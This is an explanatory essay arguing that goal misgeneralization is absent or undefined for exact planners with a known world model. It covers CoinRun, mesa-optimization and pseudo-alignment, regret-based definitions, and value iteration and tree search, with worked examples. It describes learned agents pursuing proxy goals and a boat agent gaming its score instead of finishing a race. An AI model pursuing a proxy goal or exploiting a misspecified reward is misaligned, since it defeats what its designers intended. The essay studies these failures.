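# Why goal misgeneralization cannot arise in exact planners with a known world model

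## Goal misgeneralization and exact planning

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of learned systems in which a system trained on correct feedback stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. An exact planner instead computes the best action from the rules of its current situation and a statement of what counts as success there. If both are correct, goal misgeneralization cannot arise, because the planner doesn't rely on anything learned from earlier situations.

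The claim matters because a planner is an obvious choice for studying goal misgeneralization without neural networks, but a study that uses an exact planner with a known world model will find none.

### The basic terms

Most work on the subject comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by acting and receiving scores. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the player, enemies and walls in a video game. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action. The reward function gives each step a numerical score, and so defines a goal. The intended goal is the one that the true reward function defines, assuming its designers wrote it correctly.

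A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state. To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards that each one collects, usually with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the standard form, in which the value of a policy π is an average over chance events:

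V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Training is the period in which a learning algorithm adjusts the policy based on the rewards the policy earns. Deployment is the later use of the finished policy, often in situations that differ from those in training. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its numerical weights.

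### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated goal misgeneralization experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and everything else gives 0. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot do well by memorizing a few routes. The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with only the pixels on the screen as input. In all of those levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

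Then they moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though the reward function had only ever rewarded it for getting the coin.

Both "run right" and "run to the wall" fit the agent's behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept going right every time, which suggests it had learned to run right. In the same training run, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were high near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

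The coin did have some effect on the agents' behavior, though. The researchers calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and the trained agents missed it less often.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), the failure became much rarer, and more randomization reduced it further. The same kind of network with the same reward function could evidently learn to go for the coin once going right was a bad way to get it in some training levels.

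Researchers have since reproduced and extended the finding. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did so in grid mazes, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Incompetence and badly written rewards

Besides goal misgeneralization, a trained agent can do badly in a new situation because of a capability failure, in which it stops acting competently towards any goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a simulated 3D world where an expert partner showed the way. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent had a capability failure: it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When the expert was replaced with a partner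 that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new partner around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, which is goal misgeneralization. Standing still would have scored about zero, so the agent's competence made the outcome worse.

"Follow the partner" is the agent's goal in the sense that it describes the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally, let alone to have a desire.

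The other neighbouring failure is *misspecification*, in which the reward function does not express what its designers wanted. The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on the game in 2016 with the in-game score as the reward, expecting the score to reflect success in the race. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and their layout let the agent score highly without finishing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between misspecification and misgeneralization, and uses the coin experiment as its example of misgeneralization.

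Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification by the agent's score on the reward function as written. The boat scored well, while the CoinRun agent scored badly in levels where the coin had been moved. Watching the agent without reading the reward function is not always enough, because an agent carelessly rewarded for reaching the wall could have run past the coin in the same way.

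### Why correct feedback was not enough

The CoinRun agent received correct feedback on every training level but still learned the wrong goal because its training was underspecified. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. The paper's simplest comparison is to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. For example, (5, 5) and (2, 8) both solve x + y = 10, and the equation gives no reason to prefer either, but x − y is 0 for the first pair and −6 for the second.

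In CoinRun, the training levels correspond to the equation, and "go to the coin" and "go right" are two of its solutions. On every level with the coin at the far right, pursuing either one produces the same behaviour and earns the same reward. "Go right" is therefore a proxy goal, which is a goal that differs from the intended one but leads to the same or nearly the same behaviour in training and different behaviour in deployment. Training helps when it includes a distinguishing situation, in which pursuing the proxy goal scores badly on the intended goal. The 2% of levels with a displaced coin provided such situations, while another million levels with the coin at the far right would not have helped.

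Distinguishing situations can also be present in training but too rare to rule out the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for training that stops slightly short of the best possible policy. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and training may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, then at least one of these acceptable policies pursues the proxy goal in deployment. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and ε is 0.02, a policy that fails every distinguishing level loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop at that policy.

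When several candidates fit the data equally well, which one training produces depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to favour some solutions over others. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off a training run, could yield predictors that behaved differently under new conditions. Langosco and colleagues found an inductive bias in an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young, using their own networks and mazes, found that shape tended to influence the choice more strongly than colour. The result seems to depend a good deal on the details of the set-up, which makes it hard to predict from the reward function alone.

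### What "exact" and "known" require

An exact planner returns an action that is optimal for the model and reward it uses. It does not accept actions that are only within ε of the best, or fill gaps with estimates that did well on past data. Exact planners exist, at least for small problems. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) describes dynamic programming, the classic family of methods, as guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy when a model is available.

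The literature uses "known" loosely. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* counts a model as known if a program can query it for the next state and reward, even if the program learned the model from data. That definition is too broad here. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) more helpfully distinguishes planning on transition rules that come with the problem, which are perfect, from planning on learned ones, whose prediction errors accumulate quickly over many steps. The opening claim requires a known world model of the first kind. Such a model consists of the true transition rules of the planner's actual situation, which the planner is given and does not have to learn.

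The world model also has to include the true reward. People often use "world model" for the physics alone, but a planner that knows only the physics has no reason to prefer a coin to a wall. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents the textbook framework as assuming both a known transition function and a reward function that completely describes the task.

Suppose such a planner is in one of the levels where the CoinRun agent failed. The coin lies on a ledge that the planner can reach at step 20, and the end wall is 60 steps away along the ground. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, taking the coin is worth 10 × 0.999²⁰, or about 9.80, and running along the ground to the wall is worth 0, so the planner goes to the ledge. If the coin is instead beside the wall, at step 60, running right is worth 10 × 0.999⁶⁰, or about 9.42, so the planner runs right. Even if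 it had already solved a thousand levels of this second kind, it would still go to the ledge in the first level, because its calculation there uses none of those earlier answers.

### Why anyone would try a planner

The CoinRun agents and the systems in Shah and colleagues' main examples were neural networks. Experiments like these combine a neural network, learning from limited data, and an optimizer pushing towards higher reward, so we can't tell from them alone which of these the failure requires. A natural next step is to remove the network and see whether the failure still occurs. A planner is an attractive replacement because it has no opaque weights, its optimization is explicit, and a researcher can check each step of its calculation by hand.

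One hypothesis is that goal misgeneralization is specific to neural networks, because something about how they represent images and adjust their weights draws them towards proxy goals. If so, systems built differently would largely avoid it. A competing hypothesis is that it is a problem of optimization and learning in general, so any procedure that selects a candidate for doing well on ambiguous training data can select one with the wrong goal.

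The first has some support from Langosco and colleagues, who think that because proxies are so common, the outcome depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. Those biases differ between kinds of learner. A more general argument supports the second. Shah and colleagues state that their account applies to any learning system, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a similar lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* without mentioning neural networks. If the training situations cannot distinguish between two goals that diverge badly elsewhere, and the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may return an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The lemma shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens. A learner without a neural network could be open to the failure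 in principle and still almost never show it, so the question calls for experiments as well as proofs.

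## What value iteration and tree search compute

Value iteration and exhaustive tree search are two standard ways to plan exactly. Value iteration finds the best action for every state, while tree search finds it only for the planner's current state. Neither uses anything from earlier situations.

### The Bellman equation

The optimal value of a state, written V*(s), is the average discounted reward an agent collects if it starts in state s and acts optimally from then on. The Bellman optimality equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

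V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum runs over all next states, and maxₐ is the highest total over all actions. Each state has one such equation. As Kaelbling, Littman and Moore explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, the equations have exactly one solution, and an agent that knows it can act optimally by taking the action with the highest total in each state.

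Value iteration solves the equations by repetition. It starts with any value for each state, puts those values into the right-hand side, and uses the results as the new values:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) ]

A sweep is one pass over all the states. To see why sweeps reduce the error, suppose we apply one sweep to each of two sets of values that differ by at most d in any state. For any state and action, the reward is the same in both calculations, so it cancels when we subtract, leaving the average gap between the next states' values, multiplied by γ. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, averaging over next states cannot increase the largest gap, and discounting then shrinks it to at most γd. Taking the best action keeps the gap within γd, because if no action's total differs by more than that, the highest totals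 can't either.

Now let one of the two sets be the optimal values, which a sweep leaves unchanged. The distance between the other set and the optimal values is its error, so

largest error after k sweeps ≤ γᵏ × largest error at the start

Since γ is less than 1, the right-hand side goes to zero for any starting values. The model and the reward alone determine the values the process converges to. This result is well established, and *CertRL* (2020) presents convergence proofs for value iteration that the proof assistant Coq can check.

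The discount factor also determines how fast value iteration converges. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calculates that cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes 44 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99. By the same formula, it would take 4,603 sweeps when γ is 0.999, the value Langosco and colleagues used for CoinRun.

The values may approach the optimal ones without ever reaching them. But a planner only needs values accurate enough to pick the right action, and in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the actions that look best become optimal after a finite number of sweeps. A related method, policy iteration, makes it easy to tell when the policy is optimal. It calculates the value of a complete policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and stops when no switch helps. On an economic growth model with 1,000 states,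 Rawat needed 567 sweeps of value iteration but only 11 rounds of policy iteration.

### A corridor with cheese

An agent moves in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. It can step left or right, and the episode ends when it enters cell 0 or cell 4. One of those two cells contains cheese. Entering that cell gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

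The cheese is in cell 4, and every cell starts with a value of 0. The end cells stay at 0 because nothing more can happen there.

| Sweep | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Only cell 3 is next to the cheese, so only its value changes in the first sweep. In the second, cell 2 gets 0.9 × 1 from its neighbour, and in the third, cell 1 gets 0.9 × 0.9. The fourth sweep changes nothing, so these values solve the Bellman equation. In all three cells, the better action is to go right.

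Now move the cheese to cell 0, and suppose the planner carelessly starts from the old values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. In the first sweep, cell 1 gets 1 for stepping left into the cheese. Cell 2 gets 0.9 × 1 from the outdated value of cell 3. Cell 3 gets 0.9 × 0.9 for stepping left, since stepping right now ends the episode with nothing. The new values are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which are already correct. From cell 2, going left is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going right is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the planner turns left. (Going right is worth more than 0 only because the agent could still turn around in cell 3.)

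The corridor's symmetry makes this correction unusually fast. The starting values affect the number of sweeps but not the answer. If the planner starts with a value of 10 in every cell, which is more than any policy could earn, it takes 24 sweeps to reach the same 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

### Searching a tree

Tree search starts from the current state and branches into each available action, then into the states each action could lead to, and so on. The planner then works backwards from the ends of the branches. It values each action at the average value of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and each state at the value of its best action. This procedure, called expectimax, applies the Bellman equation only to states the agent could reach from its current state.

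In the corridor, with the cheese in cell 0 and the agent in cell 2, a tree two steps deep is enough to find the best move. Going left twice reaches the cheese and is worth 0.9. Going right twice ends the episode and is worth 0. The other two sequences return the agent to cell 2 without a reward. The cheese is two steps from there, so these sequences can reach it on the fourth step at the earliest, which would be worth at most 0.9³ = 0.729. The planner can therefore stop searching and go left. A tree one step deep would not reach the cheese, so it would give no reason to prefer either direction. In larger problems, programs often have to stop searching before they reach the rewards and use an estimate instead, which may be learned.

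Random outcomes make the tree larger but don't change the principle. Suppose one move in ten fails and leaves the agent where it was. A tree one step deep from cell 1, next to the cheese, gives a value of 0.9. Two steps give 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.981, and three give about 0.988. The exact value is 0.9 / 0.91, or about 0.989.

In a two-player game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the corresponding procedure is minimax. The planner takes the highest value at its own turns and the lowest at its opponent's, assuming the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the planner. Alpha–beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the decision and still returns a move with the same minimax value as a full search.

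Monte Carlo tree search, by contrast, samples the tree. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced the best-known version, UCT. It simulates many episodes from the current state and records the average return of each action it tries. To choose an action inside a simulation, it adds to each average a bonus proportional to √(ln t / n), where t is the number of visits to that state and n is the number of times it has tried that action. The bonus makes the search occasionally return to neglected actions, while most simulations still go to promising ones.

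Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, UCT's probability of choosing the wrong action falls to zero as the number of episodes grows to infinity, so UCT is exact only in the limit. It can still do well long before that. In random game trees with two moves per turn and 20 turns, they found that UCT settled on the correct move after examining about as many final positions as alpha–beta did. If UCT stops too soon, it may choose badly, but without a learned estimate the mistake comes from unlucky or insufficient samples of the present situation, not from earlier situations.

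### Planners and learners as functions

The three methods take these inputs and return these outputs:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Transition rule, reward function, discount factor, any starting values | The optimal value and action for every state |
| Exhaustive tree search | Transition rule, reward function, discount factor, current state | An optimal action for the current state |
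| Monte Carlo tree search | The same as exhaustive search, plus a number of episodes and a random seed | An action that is more likely to be optimal the longer the search runs |

The methods in the middle column have no training set. They select actions only by how well those actions do in the model of the current situation.

Value iteration resembles training in that both repeatedly adjust a set of numbers until an error is small. Rawat describes dynamic programming, which includes value iteration, and reinforcement learning as two ways to solve the Bellman equation that differ in the information they need. Dynamic programming uses the transition rule to average over all possible next states, and it updates every state in each sweep. Reinforcement learning uses only the transitions that the agent experiences. An agent trained without encountering cheese on the left has no data about what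 to do there, while value iteration calculates the answer from the rules.

This difference is easier to see if we write both procedures as functions. A planner takes a model M and a reward function R and returns a policy π:

π = Plan(M, R)

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses nearly the same notation to study human behaviour. It treats the environment as given and defines a planner as any function from reward functions to policies. This definition covers exact planners as well as bad ones, such as an "indifferent" planner that returns the same policy for every reward.

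A learner takes training data D and an inductive bias B:

π = Learn(D, B)

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate hypotheses, and that choosing this set means choosing a bias. (They call the set a "model", but it is not a world model.) Some accounts leave out the second input and treat a learning algorithm as a function of the data alone, but even an algorithm that takes only data must have a bias built in.

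Suppose a learner trains on a thousand corridors with the cheese always in cell 4. "Go to the cheese" and "go right" both fit D perfectly, so B determines which policy the learner returns. If it returns "go right", moving the cheese to cell 0 afterwards doesn't change the policy, because a finished policy doesn't take the new reward function as an input. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a finished policy behaves like an indifferent planner.

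When the cheese moves, the exact planner gets a new R and recalculates Plan(M, R). Neither D nor B is an input, so changing them cannot change the result. Since the result is optimal for the true reward, the planner never follows a proxy goal at the expense of the intended one. At most, two actions are equally good for the intended goal and the planner has to pick one arbitrarily.

Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes learners, which derive a function from data or experience, from solvers, which compute the output for each new input from a model. He compares two programs that play Atari video games about equally well. DQN, a neural network, needs a lot of training and then plays very fast, while IW(1), a planner, needs no training but takes about half a second to compute each move. IW(1) shows that a program can play these games without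 a training set, though it isn't exact, since it discards any state that contains nothing new.

### What exact planning costs

Exact planning is mostly limited to problems that are small or have a convenient structure. One reason is that somebody has to supply the correct transition rule and reward function before any calculation can start. Rawat notes that in some domains, such as physics simulations for robots, building a simulator is easier than writing down a full model.

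The larger difficulty is usually computation. In each sweep, value iteration considers every action in every state, and each action may lead to any other state. The work per sweep therefore grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, although it is less when each action has only a few possible results. The number of states can itself be very large, because n variables with ten possible values each give 10ⁿ states. Six such variables give a million.

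Rawat timed dynamic programming on a simulated wind farm with a battery, where the planner sets how much to charge or discharge each hour. With three variables (wind, price and battery level), it took 36.7 seconds. With a fourth it took 317.5 seconds, and with five or six it ran past its ten-minute limit. The extra variables had no effect on the reward, but the planner still had to go through their values. Three learning methods each trained in under a minute at every size. The best of them, a neural network, came within 1% of the planner's return where a comparison was possible. These times probably understate how long exact planning would take, because the planner rounded each variable to seven levels and estimated its averages from 20 samples.

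Tree search avoids listing every state, but the number of branches multiplies with each step. In the CoinRun level described earlier, the end wall was 60 steps away. Even with two actions per step, there are 2⁶⁰ sequences of that length, or more than a quintillion.

A problem's structure can sometimes make exact planning feasible even when there are too many states to search. Geffner gives the example of stacking blocks, where the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of blocks. If the goal is to put one particular block on another, a search that keeps only states containing a pair of facts not seen together before still finds a shortest plan, in time that grows only polynomially. Most problems can't be simplified this way, and designers then often replace part of the calculation with something learned. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess and Go with a tree search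 guided by a neural network.

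## Is the failure undefined or merely absent?

Suppose a researcher runs an exact planner in 1,000 levels with the coin in a random place, and it goes to the coin every time. The researcher could report a goal misgeneralization rate of 0%, meaning that the failure is defined for a planner but didn't happen, or "not applicable", because a system without training has nothing to misgeneralize. Either result could have been entered before the first run. Definitions based on behaviour support 0%, while accounts of how training produces the failure support "not applicable".

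### Selection by training score

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out the idea three years before Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it. They were concerned with training that produces an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer, and the objective it uses (such as reward) the base objective. If the trained model does a search of its own, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and its objective the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

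Assuming that the model finds the best policy for its own objective, they summarize the arrangement in two lines:

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and argmax means "the choice that gives the highest value". In the lower line, the model picks the policy that does best on the mesa-objective. In the upper line, training picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. Training compares policies by their scores on the training data, so it can still pick a model with the wrong mesa-objective if that model's policy scores well there.

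Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent rewarded for reaching doors could learn to seek red things instead, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. They call such a model pseudo-aligned.

The lower line on its own describes an exact planner. When a programmer gives the planner the true reward, O_base replaces O_mesa in that line, and the upper line disappears. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly count planning algorithms as optimizers, so their definition includes the planner, but it never went through a selection step that could have left it with a different objective. In this framework, then, exact optimization doesn't produce the failure by itself.

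Later work dropped the requirement of an internal search. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can occur without a mesa-optimizer, and that a mesa-optimizer need not misgeneralize.

### Shah and colleagues' definition

Shah and colleagues keep the selection step. They start with a family of functions f_θ, one for each setting of the parameters θ. For an agent, each function is a policy. Learning selects a function by its score on a training dataset, and misgeneralization can occur when that score leaves the choice underspecified.

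Goal misgeneralization is the special case in which the learned function meets three conditions in the test setting:

- It is capable of achieving the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as "capable" of a task if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well, for example with a different prompt or a little extra training. Its behaviour is "consistent" with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. The capability condition excludes agents that could not have achieved the intended goal, whose failures Shah and colleagues would class as capability failures.

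The selection step is hard to apply to an exact planner. If we treat the world model and the reward as its parameters, we get a family with one planner for each combination, but the researcher supplies the correct model and reward rather than choosing among the planners by their training scores. If we instead treat the sweeps of value iteration as training, the training data would be the states of the current situation. That is also the test situation, so the planner couldn't perform well in training and badly in the test.

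A broader notion of training data doesn't help either. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent chops down trees for reward and never stops learning, so there is no separate test phase. They therefore count everything the agent has experienced so far as its training data. An exact planner may also have a long past, but its past has no effect on what it does next.

The three conditions on behaviour are much easier to check. In a toy example from the same paper, a program books flights by maximizing a weighted sum of features such as cost and number of stops, and Shah and colleagues count changing the weights as quick tuning. By that standard, an exact planner meets the capability condition for any goal that someone can write as a reward function for its world model. Its behaviour may also be consistent with some other goal. When the coin is beside the end wall, for instance, the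 behaviour fits "go right" as well as "go to the coin". The remaining condition is that the behaviour is inconsistent with the intended goal. An exact planner never meets this condition, so the failure is absent if we judge by behaviour.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning. Informally, it occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function from the one it was trained on.

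"Appears to optimize" needs some care, because any behaviour is optimal for some objective. As Hubinger and colleagues observe, even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Langosco and colleagues therefore use a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, one treating the system as an agent pursuing a goal and the other as a device that maps inputs to outputs. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "turn on the heating when it's too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

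The test uses only behaviour. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

For a trajectory τ, which is a record of what the system did, the test compares two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

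p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The agent mixture, p_agt(τ), takes the probability that an agent pursuing a reward function R would produce the trajectory τ, weights it by the prior probability η_agt(R), and sums over all possible R. The device mixture, p_dev(τ), does the same for devices d. Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in a test environment outside the training distribution, its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories.

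Exact planning is part of this test. To calculate p_agt(τ | R), Orseau and colleagues first work out the best actions for the goal R. They then assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. An agent with ε = 0 acts as an exact planner would. Since ε is unknown, they average the path's probability over all values of ε from 0 to 1. For a path of 10 steps, with four possible actions and one best action at each step, the result is 1/11 if the agent always took the best action and 1/330 if it made one mistake. Moving at random would produce any particular path of this length about once in a million tries.

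Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20 × 20 gridworld, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Every accessible square was a possible goal. The devices could react only to their last move and the kind of cell ahead of them. The researchers did not train any policies for this check. They generated four types of path by rule, with these results:

| Type of path | Rule for generating it | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
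|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual place, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves, then the memorized route if the path happens to cross it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

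Lower numbers in the two logarithm columns mean higher probabilities. For the misgeneralizing paths, the agent explanation is about 8 million times more probable than the device explanation (14.1 against 30), if the logarithms are natural. For the capability failure, the device explanation is slightly more probable (69 against 72).

An exact planner in this gridworld would produce the robust paths. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so with any discounting the shortest path is optimal. The planner therefore clearly counts as an agent, as does the misgeneralizing policy. Unlike that policy, the planner does not meet the low-reward condition, because it reaches the real goal as quickly as possible, so it does not misgeneralize.

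*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never specify what counts as low reward. This matters for a planner when even the best policy earns little. Suppose the coin is 3,000 steps away. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, going straight to it is worth about 0.50. If "low" meant anything below 1, the planner would count as misgeneralizing even though no policy could do better.

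The obvious repair is to compare the planner's reward with what other policies could earn in the same situation. An exact planner always matches the best policy, so it can't do worse than a random one. To separate harmful results from merely imperfect ones, Marklund and colleagues suggest a comparison with the value obtained if nobody deploys an agent. The planner does at least that well too, provided it has an option equivalent to not being deployed.

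### Regret in every level

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the comparison with the best policy, and call the shortfall regret:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

In this notation, θ is a level, not a set of weights, and V(π; θ) is the value of policy π in that level under the intended goal. A policy takes both the level and the state as inputs, so a planner that recalculates for every new level is an ordinary policy in this formalism. The formula does not depend on how the policy was obtained. The planner achieves the highest possible value in every level, so its regret is 0 in each level and on average over any mixture of levels.

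In the corridor from the previous section, with the cheese in cell 0 and the agent in cell 2, the best policy is worth 0.9. A policy that always goes right is worth 0, so its regret is 0.9, while the planner goes left and has no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorems concern the policies that different training objectives permit, but the planner's zero regret follows from the definitions alone. The failure is therefore defined for a planner here and provably absent.

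Friedl and colleagues offer a newer definition that suits a planner even better. They treat an agent as a function that takes a change in the environment and returns a policy for the changed environment, which is how an exact planner with a known world model works. They call an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal after every possible change, and the planner meets this standard by construction.

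Under one definition, an agent misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the intended goal in all the training situations, but in new situations is optimal for some other goal and does very badly on the intended one. The planner has no training situations, but this doesn't matter. Whichever situations we label as training, the planner is optimal for the intended goal in every situation, so it can't do very badly on that goal anywhere.

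### The present king of France

The question of whether the failure is undefined or absent resembles an old dispute about the sentence "The present King of France is bald". France had no king when Bertrand Russell discussed the sentence in *On Denoting* (1905). He analysed it as a claim that exactly one person is now king of France and that this person is bald, which makes it false. P. F. Strawson disagreed in *On Referring* (1950), using a similar sentence about a wise king. He argued that someone who utters such a sentence takes it for granted that there is a king, and that if there isn't one, the question of whether the statement is true or false doesn't arise. Philosophers now call such an assumption a presupposition.

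The corresponding sentence here is "The goal that the planner learned in training is wrong". On Russell's analysis, this sentence is false because the planner learned no goal in training, so the failure is absent. On Strawson's, the sentence is neither true nor false because it presupposes that the planner learned a goal, so the failure is undefined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralization as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data, which raises the same problem because the planner drew no lessons.

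The best argument for "undefined" is that goal misgeneralization concerns what a system carries over from training. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both class it as a type of generalization failure, and a system that doesn't generalize from earlier cases can't generalize wrongly. A pocket calculator that returns 56 for 7 × 8, for example, has not generalized from earlier sums, either correctly or incorrectly. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition also mentions a test environment outside the training distribution, and a planner has no training distribution. The usual remedy, more varied training levels, therefore makes no sense for a planner.

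The best argument for "absent" is that we can apply the behavioural tests without knowing a system's history. Suppose a researcher tests two sealed boxes, one containing a trained network and the other an exact planner, in levels with displaced coins. The researcher can measure each box's regret and check whether its behaviour looks goal-directed. If the failure were undefined for planners, the researcher would have to open the boxes before recording the results, even if both behaved identically.

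The gridworld check supports this argument. None of the paths came from a trained policy, yet Langosco and colleagues classified one type as goal misgeneralization. They chose the paths to imitate trained agents, with the goal's usual place standing in for a training history, and a defender of "undefined" could cite this in reply. But the calculation uses only the path, the possible goals and the possible devices, not the history.

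The failure is therefore better described as "absent" under the formal definitions, because each includes a condition on behaviour that the planner does not meet. "Undefined" still fits the mechanism that Hubinger and colleagues described, because nothing selected the planner's goal by its training score.

Russell's analysis also shows how a report of 0% could mislead. "The King of France is not bald" can mean that there is no bald king of France, which is true, or that France has a king with hair, which is false. "The planner did not misgeneralize" can mean that it never competently pursued the wrong goal, or that it learned the right goal from its training. Only the first is true, because the planner was never trained. If a neural network trained on varied coin positions also scored 0%, the reason would be that it had learned to go for the coin. A careful results table would note beside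 the planner's 0% that it had no training.

### Certain before the first run

A researcher will observe the same thing whether goal misgeneralization is undefined for an exact planner or merely absent. If it is undefined, no run can count as an instance of it. If it is absent, the zero-regret argument applies to every level, including untested ones. In both cases, the researcher can learn very little from the experiment about what causes the failure.

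A real program could still surprise the researcher by running past the coin. The cause would be a bug in the code or an error in the supplied model or reward, and the program would then not be an exact planner with a known world model.

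## Old plans, outdated models and badly written rewards

An exact planner can still take an efficient route to the wrong place if someone reuses an old plan, supplies an outdated map or writes the wrong reward. These failures can look the same as goal misgeneralization to someone who sees only the planner's behavior.

### A stored plan

Suppose a planner solves the five-cell corridor once, with the cheese in cell 4. Value iteration returns a complete policy, which is to go right from cells 1, 2 and 3. A researcher saves this policy, moves the cheese to cell 0, and runs the policy from cell 2. The agent takes the shortest path to cell 4 and earns 0, although going left would have earned 0.9.

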